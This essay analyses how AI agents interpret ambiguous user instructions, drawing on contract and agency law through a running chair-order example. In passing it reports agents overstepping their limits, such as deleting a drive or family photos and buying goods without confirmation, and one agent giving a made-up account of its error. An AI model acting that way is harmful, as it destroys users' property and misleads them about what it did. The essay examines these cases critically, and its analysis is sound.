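# When an AI agent has correctly understood an instruction, and what contract law says about misunderstandings

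## Instructions, readings and the ways an agent can get them wrong

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by using tools. It can search a shop's website, place an order, change a file or send an email. The user, the person or firm that gives the agent a task, usually describes it in a sentence or two of ordinary language and often leaves something open. Before it acts, the agent has to settle on a *reading*, which is one meaning that the instruction could have and that the agent could act on. Judges have long faced much the same problem in contract disputes where two people agreed on some words and later found that they had understood them differently. Courts have developed rules for deciding whose reading counts and who pays for the mistake.

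Misreading an instruction matters more once software can act. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it, and with an agent that step disappears. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 261 of them, the system had done more, or reached further, than the user understood she had delegated. About a third of those 261 involved systems working largely on their own. These figures cover only reported incidents, so they can't be used to calculate how often such systems fail.

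One small order serves as the example throughout. A user writes to an agent, "Reorder the office chairs, same as last time, 20 of them." The firm's records show two past orders, the latest for model A at $180 a chair and an earlier one for model B at $420. Twenty chairs cost $3,600 on one reading and $8,400 on the other. Many people would order model A, but if a colleague placed the latest order and the user never heard of it, "last time" means model B to her.

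### From the instruction to the action

The user's sentence is only part of the text that the model receives. The provider, the company that supplies the model or the agent product, sets general rules. A deployer, a business that runs the agent under its own name, may add settings such as a list of approved shops. The text also includes the user's request, any stored memory of earlier sessions, and tool results, such as a page of search results. The harness, the software around the model, assembles this text, runs the tools and lets the agent ask the user questions.

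Some of these texts outrank others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, puts fixed "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can displace. Tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own. If the chair seller's web page contains the line "customers should order 50", the agent should treat that as a fact about the page, unless the user has told it to follow the page.

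The agent acts in a loop. The model writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its fields. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished. For the chairs, the model might make one call to search the order records, another to check the seller's current price, and a last one to place the order with a product code, a quantity and an address. Every field needs a value, but the user's sentence explicitly gives only the quantity. The order form can't record uncertainty, so the agent has to enter one product code even if it thinks the user only probably meant model A.

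Material can also be lost before it reaches the model. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, and that users may not know which parts the model still has. An agent whose harness retrieves only the latest chair order will see no ambiguity in "same as last time".

### Ambiguity and missing information

An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings. Information is missing when the instruction leaves out a goal, a fact or a limit that the agent needs to carry it out as intended. "Same as last time" is ambiguous because it could refer to either of two past orders. The chair order also leaves out a delivery date and a maximum price, so the agent has no words to interpret on those points. Lawyers call an ambiguity patent if it is apparent from the words themselves, and latent if it appears only when someone compares the words with outside facts.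 The ambiguity in the chair order is latent, since the order reads clearly until someone opens the records. For agents, it is more useful to classify an ambiguity by what the recipient can see. The chair order's ambiguity is then patent to an agent with both records and latent to an agent with only one.

Gaps seem to be much more common than ambiguities. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 online services, then sorted the defective ones. Of these, 56.0% lacked key information ("Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time) and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing, such as a film title that several films share. Another 17.3% contained errors such as mistyped login details, and 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do. These shares are a rough guide, because the volunteers were writing requests to order, not as customers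 with tasks of their own.

Agents also fail more often when information is missing than when it is ambiguous. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 computer tasks, using versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept within its limits. With full information, 76.5% of runs succeeded. That fell to 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one, and to 27.8% with ambiguous context and 19.4% with missing context. Part of the drop comes from the test's design, since nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that stopped to ask could not finish. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the tasks as often as they did with full information, but every finished run broke a limit, so none succeeded.

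### Four failures and a lucky success

*Misreading the words.* OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Wang and colleagues record a similar real case, in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. An agent would misread the chair order if it took "20 of them" to mean 20 more than last time.

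*Filling a gap wrongly.* The agent understands the words of the instruction but makes a bad choice about something they leave out. An agent has to fill some gaps. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a person who asks an assistant to send a document by overnight mail leaves the choice of carrier to the assistant. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes applying the law of civil wrongs to agents, gives a hypothetical example of a bad choice. A user asks for speaking access and meetings at Davos, and the agent commits her to a five-figure sponsorship.

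*Executing a slip literally.* A slip is wording that fails to express what its author meant. If the user types "200" instead of "20", the number has one plain meaning and the agent understands it, but the text itself is wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a user who forgets a "not", and tells its models to lean toward asking before any consequential action when they suspect such a mistake.

An agent can read an instruction correctly and still act badly, as in two cases where the instruction was easy to understand. A developer asked Google's Antigravity, a coding agent, to delete a server's cache, and it wiped the whole D: drive. According to Windows Central, the agent then stated that it had "incorrectly targeted the root" of the drive instead of the project folder. A law professor who asked Claude to renumber pages lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked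 with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

Some real incidents are hard to classify. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a columnist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to "find" the cheapest dozen eggs that he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43. It may have misread "find" as including "buy", or it may have understood the request but skipped the confirmation that OpenAI requires before a purchase. OpenAI said that Operator made a mistake and fell short of its safeguards, which is consistent with both possibilities.

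An agent's later explanation of a mistake is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model composes it after the event. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a different egg order, in which an agent put 72 eggs in a cart and its user then checked out. When the user asked why, the agent first replied that it had no good answer, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his list. He replied that the list had no such line, and the agent withdrew the explanation and offered no other. Antigravity's account of the D: drive is weak evidence for the same reason.

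An agent can also misread an instruction and still get the right result by luck. Suppose it takes "last time" to mean the order at the bottom of its list, which happens to run from newest to oldest, and so it orders model B. The user had model B in mind, so she never learns that the agent misunderstood her. If she later buys a different model and asks for the same again, the agent will still order model B, and this time the chairs will be wrong. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence of a correct reading, and repetition is a better check. Huang and colleagues ran each task three times. With the Codex harness, agents facing unclear instructions succeeded at least once in 36.1% of cases but all three times in only 9.7%. Other things also vary between runs, but guessing may well explain much of the gap.

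### Four tests of a correct reading

We can judge a reading against four main standards: the literal words, what the user privately meant, what a reasonable reader would take her to mean, and what serves her interests. With the chair order alone, some of these standards lead to the same reading, but they lead to different readings if we add three facts. The user has model B in mind, because she does not know of her colleague's order for model A. The firm has moved since that order, which went to the old office. And the seller now stocks a model C, which is as good as model B and costs $170.

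| Test | What the agent should order |
|---|---|
| Literal words | 20 of model A, to the old office |
| Private meaning | 20 of model B, to the new office |
| Reasonable reader | 20 of model A, to the new office |
| User's interests | 20 of model C, to the new office |

Three of the four have counterparts in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, in which Gabriel (2020), a researcher at DeepMind, discusses what an AI system might align with. He uses King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, to argue against following instructions literally. Intentions are a better target, but people sometimes intend harm or base their intentions on bad information. An agent also cannot inspect what the user privately meant and has only her words and their context. Her past behavior doesn't settle this by itself, because many different preferences fit the same behavior. Two chair orders, for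 example, could come from a firm that has begun to economize or from one that buys model A for meeting rooms and model B for desks.

A test based on the user's interests would protect her from her own errors, but it would also let the agent overrule her about her own furniture. Gabriel sees much to recommend in this test, though he finds it incomplete because a person isn't always entitled to what is in her interest.

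His list doesn't include the reasonable reader, a hypothetical competent person who has the recipient's information and must decide what the words meant. Contract lawyers call this approach the objective theory. The reasonable reader's answer depends on the information available. If the records also named the person who placed each order, a reasonable reader might well choose model B. The drawback, as the table shows, is that this approach can hold the user to chairs she never had in mind.

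Providers combine the tests. OpenAI tells its models to consider intent and context as well as wording, and to assume that users have the goals of "an average, reasonable human being". That describes a reasonable user, which is slightly different from a reasonable reader. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, want requests interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". They also ask Claude to weigh the user's deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, and to find the most plausible interpretation of what the user wants. They leave the weight of each to judgment.

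Researchers mostly measure agents against what the user had in mind, and this affects their results. Huang and colleagues score every run against the full original task, including constraints they had removed from the agent's view, so no run succeeded when the constraints were missing. Some of those agents read their instructions correctly by the standard of a reasonable reader.

### Variants of the chair order

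Four changes to the example bring out different problems:

- The user types "200" for "20". At model A's price the order comes to $36,000 instead of $3,600.
- The seller's website lists the $420 chair at $4.20, so that 20 of them cost $84. This time the slip is the seller's.
- The seller has discontinued the model that the user wants, and she has not mentioned substitutes.
- The seller takes returns but keeps a 15% restocking fee. Sending back 20 chairs costs $540 for model A and $1,260 for model B.

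### Three relationships

A purchase through an agent puts the user in three relationships, and the law differs for each.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, is the body of law closest to the relationship between user and AI agent. It gives a human agent actual authority, a power that depends on what he reasonably believes his principal wants. It fits software imperfectly because software cannot pay for its mistakes. As Riedl and Desai explain, a human agent who spends $150 against a limit of $100 may have to pay the difference himself. An AI agent "can owe nothing", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so its duties have to fall on someone else. Agency law can still supply a standard for reading instructions, and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) predicts that courts will instinctively turn to it.

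Contract law governs the relationship between the user and the counterparty, the outside person or firm the agent deals with, which here is the chair seller. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, treat it as settled US law that software can form contracts for its users under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states.

The user's relationship with the provider rests mainly on the terms of service, which are also a contract, and secondarily on tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Agency law may also apply. Stern and Greenwood argue that a company that operates a shopping agent for customers may itself be the customers' legal agent, with a duty to act in their best interests, depending on the terms and on how the customer set up the agent. A separate deployer adds another party with its own interests. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an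 item at $425 but buys it from another seller at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller.

Contract law developed mainly around the relationship between user and counterparty. Its rules on meaning assume two sides with separate interests, each of whom relies on the other's words and could have made their own clearer. An agent gives and receives nothing under an instruction, so the instruction is not a bargain of this kind. Suppose the user wanted model B and the agent ordered 20 of model A. The seller offered model A, received an order for it and shipped it, so nothing went wrong as far as the seller could tell. The misreading happened between the user and her software, which cannot pay her back. If anyone other than the user is to pay the $540 restocking fee, it will have to be the provider or the deployer.

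## The objective theory: meaning as a reasonable reader would take it

Under the objective theory of contract, a person's words and actions mean what a reasonable recipient would take them to mean. Her private intention counts only if the recipient knew or should have known about it. Courts use the theory to decide whether two parties made a contract (formation) and what the contract requires (interpretation).

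Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, gave the best-known American formulation. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* quotes his statement that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs". The parties must have said the same thing, even if they meant different things. O'Gorman's *Oliver Wendell Holmes’s Theory of Contract Law* traces this preference for overt acts over undisclosed intentions to Holmes's 1881 book *The Common Law*. Judge Learned Hand made the same point in a 1911 case that opens Solan's *Contract as Agreement* (2007). He wrote that even if "twenty bishops" proved that a party had meant something unusual by his words, the usual meaning would still bind him, unless there was a mutual mistake or something similar.

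The main argument for the theory is that people cannot observe each other's private intentions. Solan quotes the contracts scholar Randy Barnett, who argues that if those intentions controlled, a seller could insist on the deal when prices moved in her favor and otherwise produce evidence that she had meant something different. The buyer would have no way to check what she had meant.

### Lucy v. Zehmer

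American law students usually encounter the theory in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia decided in 1954. One evening in December 1952, W. O. Lucy took a partly filled bottle of whiskey into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant and offered $50,000 for Zehmer's 471.6-acre farm, which Zehmer had bought more than ten years earlier for $11,000. The two men drank and argued about whether Lucy had the money. Zehmer then wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he agreed to sell. Lucy pointed out that Zehmer's wife would have to sign too, so Zehmer tore up the first version and wrote another that began with "We". By the Zehmers' account, she signed only after her husband whispered that it was a joke. Lucy put the paper in his pocket and offered $5 to seal the bargain. Zehmer testified that he refused the money and told Lucy that he would never sell.

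The trial court dismissed Lucy's suit, but the higher court reversed and ordered Zehmer to go through with the sale. The judges doubted that he had been joking, since the discussion had lasted forty minutes or more and the paper included a condition about the title to the land. They also held that a secret joke would not have helped him, because nothing he said or did before the signing was over showed Lucy that he wasn't serious.

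Lucy's own state of mind still mattered. The court found that he believed the sale was real, because the next day he arranged for his brother to take a half share and soon afterwards he hired a lawyer to examine the title. It also found that he was "warranted in believing" it. The court's rule has an exception for a listener who knows that the speaker means something else, so Lucy would probably have lost if he had overheard the whisper. Hoffman, a contracts professor at the University of Pennsylvania, therefore calls the case mixed. He also teaches his students to doubt the finding about Lucy's belief, since a man who is sure of his bargain has less reason to hurry to formalize it.

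### The reader's background knowledge

English courts use a similar test. Lord Hoffmann (the English judge, not the American professor Hoffman) gave its most influential statement in the House of Lords' *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997, usually cited from the 1998 law reports). The case arose from a badly drafted form. Financial advisers had persuaded home owners, most of them elderly, to mortgage their homes and invest the money, and many suffered severe losses. A compensation fund paid them, and in return they signed over their legal claims to the fund, except for one kind of claim against the mortgage lender. The form described what they kept as "any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" that would reduce their debt. Rescission means undoing the mortgage. By ordinary grammar, the home owners kept every claim that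 would reduce the debt, including claims for damages.

Lord Hoffmann, with the majority, held that the home owners had kept only claims for rescission. He defined the meaning of a document as what it would convey to "a reasonable person having all the background knowledge" reasonably available to the parties when they made the contract, including "absolutely anything" that would affect how a reasonable person understood the words. Dictionaries and grammars give the meaning of words, he wrote, but people can use the wrong words and still make themselves clear. Here the background suggested a drafting mistake. The fund had little reason to pay compensation and then leave the most valuable claims with the home owners. And no lawyer who meant "any claim" would have added that bracket, which Lord Hoffmann compared to a lease that bans "any pets (whether neutered Persian cats or otherwise)".

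So an objective reading can differ from a literal one. If a firm with 22 employees has twice ordered 20 chairs and now sends an order for 200, a reasonable reader will suspect a typing error.

Lord Lloyd dissented, but he also used a reasonable reader. His was an ordinary investor who starts with the plain-language note attached to the form and has a lawyer on hand to explain the odd technical word. This investor would have thought he kept all his claims against the lender. Lord Hoffmann thought the form itself was meant for lawyers and the note for laymen. The judges disagreed partly because they imagined different people reading the same document. Anyone who tests an agent against a reasonable reader also has to choose who that reader is.

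### When a private meaning counts

Neither country's law is objective all the way through. The clearest American statement of the exceptions is section 201 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that judges often follow although no legislature enacted it. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints the text, which works in three steps:

1. If both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs, however strange it would look to an outsider.
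2. If they attached different meanings, one party's meaning governs when that party did not know of the other's meaning and the other did know of his. The same applies if he had no reason to know of the other's meaning, and the other had reason to know of his.
3. In every other case, neither party's meaning binds the other, and there may be no contract. Section 20 applies the same test to the formation of contracts.

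Judge Frank Easterbrook illustrated the first step in a case that Solan quotes. If both parties use "one Caterpillar D9G tractor" to mean "500 railroad cars full of watermelons", the contract is for watermelons. The second step requires a finding about each side's knowledge. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a North Carolina case summarized by LexPlug, the parties had understood the word "development" differently. The appeal court held that the trial judge could not conclude that they had failed to agree without first deciding whether one of them had reason to know the other's meaning.

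Solan argues that such cases are too central to be treated as exceptions. He separates three questions about an alleged promise: whether a reasonable person would infer one, whether the speaker intended one, and whether the listener took it as one. Each can be answered yes or no, which gives eight combinations.

| Would a reasonable person infer a promise? | Did the speaker intend one? | Did the listener understand one? | Does it bind the speaker? |
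|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

A purely objective theory, based only on the first column, gives the wrong answer in three rows. A theory based only on actual agreement, with "yes" in both the second and third columns, gives the wrong answer in one. In that row, a reasonable person and the listener both see a promise that the speaker never intended, as in *Lucy v. Zehmer* if Zehmer was joking.

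Solan concedes that several of his combinations seldom or never reach a court, so the number of rows is a poor guide to the number of disputes. People who agree about what they meant rarely sue each other. The one row that an actual-agreement theory gets wrong produces the famous cases, which may be why generations of lawyers have mistaken that row for the whole of the law. But a listener's sincere belief isn't enough unless it is also reasonable. When a Pepsi commercial jokingly offered a $23 million jet for seven million promotional points, a man tried to buy it for about $700,000. A court held that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously.

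Section 201 does not strictly apply between a user and her own agent, because they have no bargain with each other, but we can borrow its test for the chair order. She means model B and the agent settles on model A. If the records show that a colleague placed the model A order, the agent had reason to know her meaning, and her meaning prevails as long as she had no reason to expect model A. If the records give no names but the firm had emailed her a notice of the colleague's order, she had reason to know how the agent would read "last time", and model A prevails. If neither of them had reason to know, neither reading prevails. A court can then find that there is no contract. An agent that has already bought the chairs can't do that, so the agent would have to ask before ordering.

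"Reason to know" also suits software better than "knew", because it is much easier to determine what an agent had reason to know than whether it knew anything. An investigator can list the records the agent could have opened and consider what a reasonable person would have concluded from them.

### Four versions of objectivity

Cohen argues in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* that contract law uses four objective theories, each of which assigns fault for a different kind of carelessness or opportunism. He is writing about courts, but an AI agent would look for an instruction's meaning in different places depending on which theory it applied.

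Cohen calls the traditional version *objective as manifested*. A court looks at what one party showed the other and how the other reasonably understood it. It also compares the first party's fault in giving a misleading impression with the second party's response to it. This version dominates the rules on offer and acceptance. An agent following this version would rely on what the user had shown it, such as her message, the order records and her reactions to earlier purchases. For the chairs, this means model A, unless the records show who placed each order.

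Under the version called *objective as evidentiary*, a court considers all the evidence of what a party intended except the parties' own testimony. Cohen finds this version mainly in defenses such as unilateral mistake and duress, where the fault lies in taking advantage of someone. An agent held to this standard would have to search more widely, including in material the user never addressed to it, such as a memo comparing the two chairs for her boss. It would also need to keep good logs, because a later dispute would be decided without considering the user's account of what she had meant or the agent's account of its reasoning.

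*Objective as written* treats the document as the best evidence, and the party at fault is whoever failed to write something down or to read what the other party wrote. An agent following this approach would order 200 chairs if the user wrote 200. This works poorly for a hurried sentence from someone who expects the recipient to fill in the rest. It makes more sense for a spending limit, which a user writes down so that nobody will reinterpret it.

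Under *objective as average*, a court applies an outside standard, such as the custom of a trade. The party at fault is the one who claims afterwards to be unusual, or who failed to learn of the standard or to contract out of it. An agent using this approach would do what most people who send such a message want. It would order the latest model, send it to the current office and choose ordinary delivery.

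Language models are probably very good at this last task. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Hoffman and a co-author hid terms that the parties to real contracts had negotiated, and asked readers to predict them from the rest of the document. Ordinary people recovered about half of the terms, practicing lawyers 59% and language models 88%. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was idiosyncratic. Even then, they did better than every group of humans. By the study's estimate, around two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and the rest from the specific language of the contract.

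An agent will usually have less to work with than a whole contract, so it must rely more on those general expectations. This will serve typical users well, but users with unusual tastes will more often get the ordinary thing when they wanted something else, and the agent may have no sign that it guessed wrong.

### Whose information the reader has

The objective meaning of a contract depends on what the reasonable reader knows. Lord Hoffmann's reader has the background that was reasonably available to the parties. The official comments to the Restatement are a little broader, and include the whole situation as it appeared to the parties and sometimes facts that only one party knew but the other had reason to know. *The Objective Theory of Contract* (1974) contrasts a reasonable person in the other party's place with a "reasonable fly on the wall" who only watches. The two give different results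 if the other party knew about a mistake or helped to cause it, because the fly sees only an apparently normal deal. The fly would also be a bad judge of whether an AI agent understood an instruction, because most of the relevant context is in files that a bystander cannot see.

Suppose the agent has access to ten years of the user's email. The mailbox contains her order confirmation for model B and a note telling a colleague that the staff love those chairs, but nothing about model A. Before buying chairs, a human assistant might well search the mailbox for "chairs" but would not read all ten years of email. The agent can run the same search in seconds. A reasonable reader with the same search tool would find the confirmation and conclude that "last time" probably meant model B.

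The reader's information should include whatever the agent could easily have found, not just what it retrieved. Otherwise an agent could make almost any reading correct by looking at less. So a model can correctly read the text in front of it while the agent as a whole misreads the instruction, because the harness fetched only one order. The fix is then a better search, and a better model might not help.

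More information can also mislead. A user who connects her email can expect the agent to look up recent orders. But the mailbox may also hold her complaint from years ago that $420 is too much for a chair, and she would be surprised if the agent gave her something cheaper because of a remark she had forgotten. Lord Hoffmann's test helps here because it is limited to what was reasonably available to both parties, and a remark that one of them has long forgotten is weak common ground.

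The English test's limits on evidence are less useful to an agent. When courts interpret a contract, they exclude earlier negotiations and the parties' declarations of their own intent, and that exclusion might cover the user's note to her colleague. Lord Hoffmann attributed the exclusion to "practical policy" and said that legal interpretation differs from ordinary life in this respect. The agent isn't running a trial, and a note the user wrote before any dispute began is some of the best evidence it could have, so it should use the note.

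Suppose an agent has only the one sentence, with no email or order records. A reasonable reader in its position would understand the sentence as a request for 20 more of whatever the firm bought last, and would realize she doesn't know what that was. The agent can therefore understand the instruction and still be unable to carry it out.

Suppose the user's nickname for the model B chairs is "thrones", and she writes, "Order 20 more thrones." If she has used the word only at home, the agent has no reason to know what it means. She can't complain that the agent failed to order model B, although she could complain if it bought 20 gilded armchairs without asking. If she told the agent last month that "thrones" are model B, they have an agreed meaning and the dictionary is irrelevant. Hand allowed for this in his 1911 opinion, writing that a peculiar meaning prevails when the parties' other words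 or acts reveal it, and not because of their unexpressed intent. If the nickname appears only in her email, beside a link to model B, the agent has reason to know what it means, provided that a sensible search would find the email.

The agent may also have lost last month's explanation from its memory. She then reasonably believes that they share a meaning, but the text the model receives contains no trace of it. The agent has reason to know the nickname if we count everything she has told it, but not if we count only that text. Counting everything she has told it seems better, at least if nobody warned her that the agent forgets, because she did everything a careful speaker could do.

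None of this affects the seller, who doesn't know the nickname "thrones". After giving his watermelon example, Easterbrook added that parties may not use a shared private meaning against strangers who had no way to discover it. The agent has to translate the nickname into a product code, and if it enters the code for model A, the seller can rely on that code.

### Toomey's argument from two language models

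The discussion so far has compared an agent's reading with what a human user meant. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, removes the humans to see whether the objective theory still makes sense. As Hoffman sets it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Two language models exchange messages. The first offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and the second accepts.
2. A reasonable observer would see an offer and an acceptance. If outward signs are all that matters, the models have made a contract and the state should enforce it.
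3. The messages may not mean anything, however. Some philosophers hold that meaning is whatever a speaker is trying to communicate, and the models aren't trying to communicate. Others hold that sentences have literal meanings of their own, but even they require an intentional source before a string of words counts as communication. Clouds that happened to spell out a sentence would not be telling anyone anything.
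4. Even if the messages do mean something, nothing justifies enforcing them. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respect for people's choices and protection for those who rely on promises, all depend on the mental states of persons.
5. The strong objective theory therefore requires courts to enforce agreements that they have no reason to enforce, so it must be wrong.
6. A weaker theory survives, which Toomey takes from Solan. Courts look at outward signs because these are the most reliable evidence of what people really agreed to, and because self-serving stories told afterwards are not.

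A defender of Holmes could resist the second step. The objective theory covers how to recognize assent but leaves open who can be a party to a contract. Two language models own no widgets and have no money, so a court could refuse to enforce their exchange because it has no valid parties, without considering their minds. Toomey could reply that the law's reasons for recognizing some parties and not others may still depend on mental states.

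The last step of Toomey's argument is also open to doubt. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* the court assumed for the sake of argument that Zehmer was joking, and still made him sell. A rule of evidence can't explain that, because evidence helps a court find out what someone intended, and this court had already assumed that Zehmer did not intend to sell. Solan therefore adds a second reason, which he calls formation estoppel. If a reasonable person would take a statement as a promise, and the listener actually does, the speaker may not later deny having made one. This protects people who rely on what others tell them. Solan's theory thus rests on both evidence and reliance, but Toomey's argument includes only the part about evidence.

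Hoffman basically agrees with Toomey about the theory, but thinks that the example is too easy. He makes three replies.

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 US states, covers even automated deals that no individual reviewed. Toomey regards attributing such deals to humans as a fiction that needs its own justification. Hoffman answers that the fiction is useful because it settles which human is responsible.

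Hoffman also argues that in real disputes the models will be acting for someone's benefit. Toomey accepts that people can agree in advance to be bound by a program's output, in which case the law would enforce their agreement and not the program's. But people will often have authorized an agent without approving the particular transaction. Hoffman imagines a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that favors the suppliers. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices without knowing about the clause. The people on both sides have minds and interests, but nobody at the company agreed to the clause in any ordinary sense.

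Hoffman also gives three reasons to enforce such deals, none of which appears in Toomey's example. A supplier who has shipped goods has relied on the order. Investigating what every user intended would be expensive. And if "my agent did it, not me" were a good defense, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim responsibility for more of what the agents did.

Toomey's point about the two isolated models mostly holds despite these replies, but they make it much less relevant to purchases like the chair order. The seller is a firm run by people, who may have packed and shipped 20 chairs because of what the agent sent them. Toomey's own list of reasons covers this kind of reliance by people. His argument also raises no doubt about the meaning of the instruction itself, since a human wrote it to communicate something.

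### Understanding as conduct

Linarelli (2022), in *A Philosophy of Contract Law for Artificial Intelligence*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same doctrine. He describes the objective test as a kind of Turing test, which a machine passes if its behavior is good enough, whatever happens inside it. On this view, a mind, human or artificial, has intent because people attribute intent to it. But Linarelli thinks a contract also requires the ability to share plans and goals with someone else. He judged in 2022 that AI systems did not yet have that ability on their own, but probably would before long.

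Toomey and Linarelli could watch the same two models exchange the same messages and still disagree about whether any intent was behind them, and more messages of the same kind would not settle it. We can judge an agent's reading of an instruction without settling that question. We can take the instruction and the information available to the agent, decide which readings a reasonable person could accept, and check whether the agent acted on one of them. Repeating the test with different facts makes it stricter. A script that always reorders the newest item on the list would pass the chair test when model A is the right answer, but it would fail if the records showed that someone else had placed that order.

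An agent that passes many such variations can reliably pick out what people mean, and in that practical sense it understands instructions, whether or not it has a mind. Similarly, the court that ordered Zehmer to sell his farm did not need to decide what he was really thinking, so its order is not evidence of what he thought.

Solan's two reasons for the objective test both apply between the user and the seller, because the seller relies on the order and can lose money by it. The reliance reason largely disappears between the user and her own agent, because the software loses nothing if she meant something else. The evidence reason still applies, since the ordinary meaning of her words is usually the best guide to what she wants, but the agent should follow better evidence when it has it. If she wrote to a colleague that morning, "I'm getting 20 more of the $420 chairs," and the agent can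 see that email, it should order model B, even though a stranger with only the instruction and the list of past orders would choose model A.

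## Acting for someone else: the reasonable reading of ambiguous orders

An AI agent that follows what the user wants, even where her words suggest something else, acts like a good broker. A seller who receives an offer can read it with his own profit in mind, and he can turn it down. A broker who takes an order has already agreed to act for the client and under her control, and she can change or cancel the order until he carries it out. The order should therefore be read according to what the client wanted, as far as the broker could tell. Agency law covers this kind of relationship, so it applies to the user and her AI agent more directly than contract law does.

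### Actual authority and its parts

The leading American statement of agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a counterpart to the contracts Restatement. Under section 2.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent has actual authority for an act if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to do it and his belief is consistent with what she has conveyed to him. This test has three parts, and any of them can fail while the others are met.

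The human agent's belief has to rest on the principal's words or conduct toward him, which the Restatement calls "manifestations". An assistant who correctly guesses that his employer would love a certain painting has no authority to buy it if she never indicated that he should.

The human agent must also actually believe that the principal wants the action taken. Suppose an assistant is sure that the user means model B, but he orders model A because its maker sends him a gift card. A stranger might think model A was a sensible reading of the order, but the assistant has no authority to buy it, because he didn't think the user wanted it. Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints a subtler example. A photographer lets her business manager endorse and deposit checks, and the manager believes that this is all she may do. A magazine then sends a check with a line on the back stating that endorsement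 releases all claims against the magazine. By the test in section 2.01, the manager has no actual authority to give up those claims. An AI agent faces the same problem whenever it has to tick a box accepting the seller's terms at checkout.

Finally, the belief must be reasonable, as judged under section 2.02. If the human agent knows what the principal means by her words, her meaning controls. Otherwise, the words are read as a reasonable person in his position would read them in context, given the circumstances he has notice of and his duty of loyalty to her. His authority also covers acts necessary or incidental to her objectives, as he reasonably understands them. In Open Casebook's example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system.

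Much of this resembles section 201 of the contracts Restatement, which also puts a known private meaning first. But an agent's duty of loyalty changes how it should read an order. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) quotes the agency scholar Deborah DeMott, according to whom a human agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities to benefit himself or a third party without the principal's consent. So an agent can't treat a commission on model B as a reason to think the user meant model B.

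The two Restatements also differ on what happens when two readings are equally reasonable. A buyer and a seller who understood their terms differently may have no contract. A human agent, however, has authority if his own reading of the principal's order was reasonable, and he doesn't have to show that the principal should have foreseen that reading. The agency rule is much more useful when somebody has already carried out the order.

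The belief must also be reasonable at the moment the agent acts. Under section 3.09, authority ends once circumstances should lead the human agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the user schedules the chair order for next quarter, and before then the firm announces that it is closing half its offices. An AI agent that can see the announcement should no longer treat the old instruction as permission to buy 20 chairs.

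### Ireland v Livingston

The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to ask a firm in Mauritius to buy him 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less would not matter if that helped the firm to get a suitable ship. The firm could find only about 400 tons at his price, so it bought and shipped those, and Livingston refused to take them. He read his order as a request for a single cargo of roughly 500 tons, so 400 was too few. The firm had read it as a request to buy as much as the price limit allowed, up to about 500 tons.

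The firm lost in the lower court but won in the House of Lords. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the human agent acts in good faith on one of them, the principal can't disown the act by saying he meant the other, since he should have written a clearer order.

The rule was especially fair because the parties were so far apart. A letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks, and by the time an answer came back the sugar might have been sold to someone else. The human agent must still prove that the words can fairly bear his reading and that he adopted it honestly.

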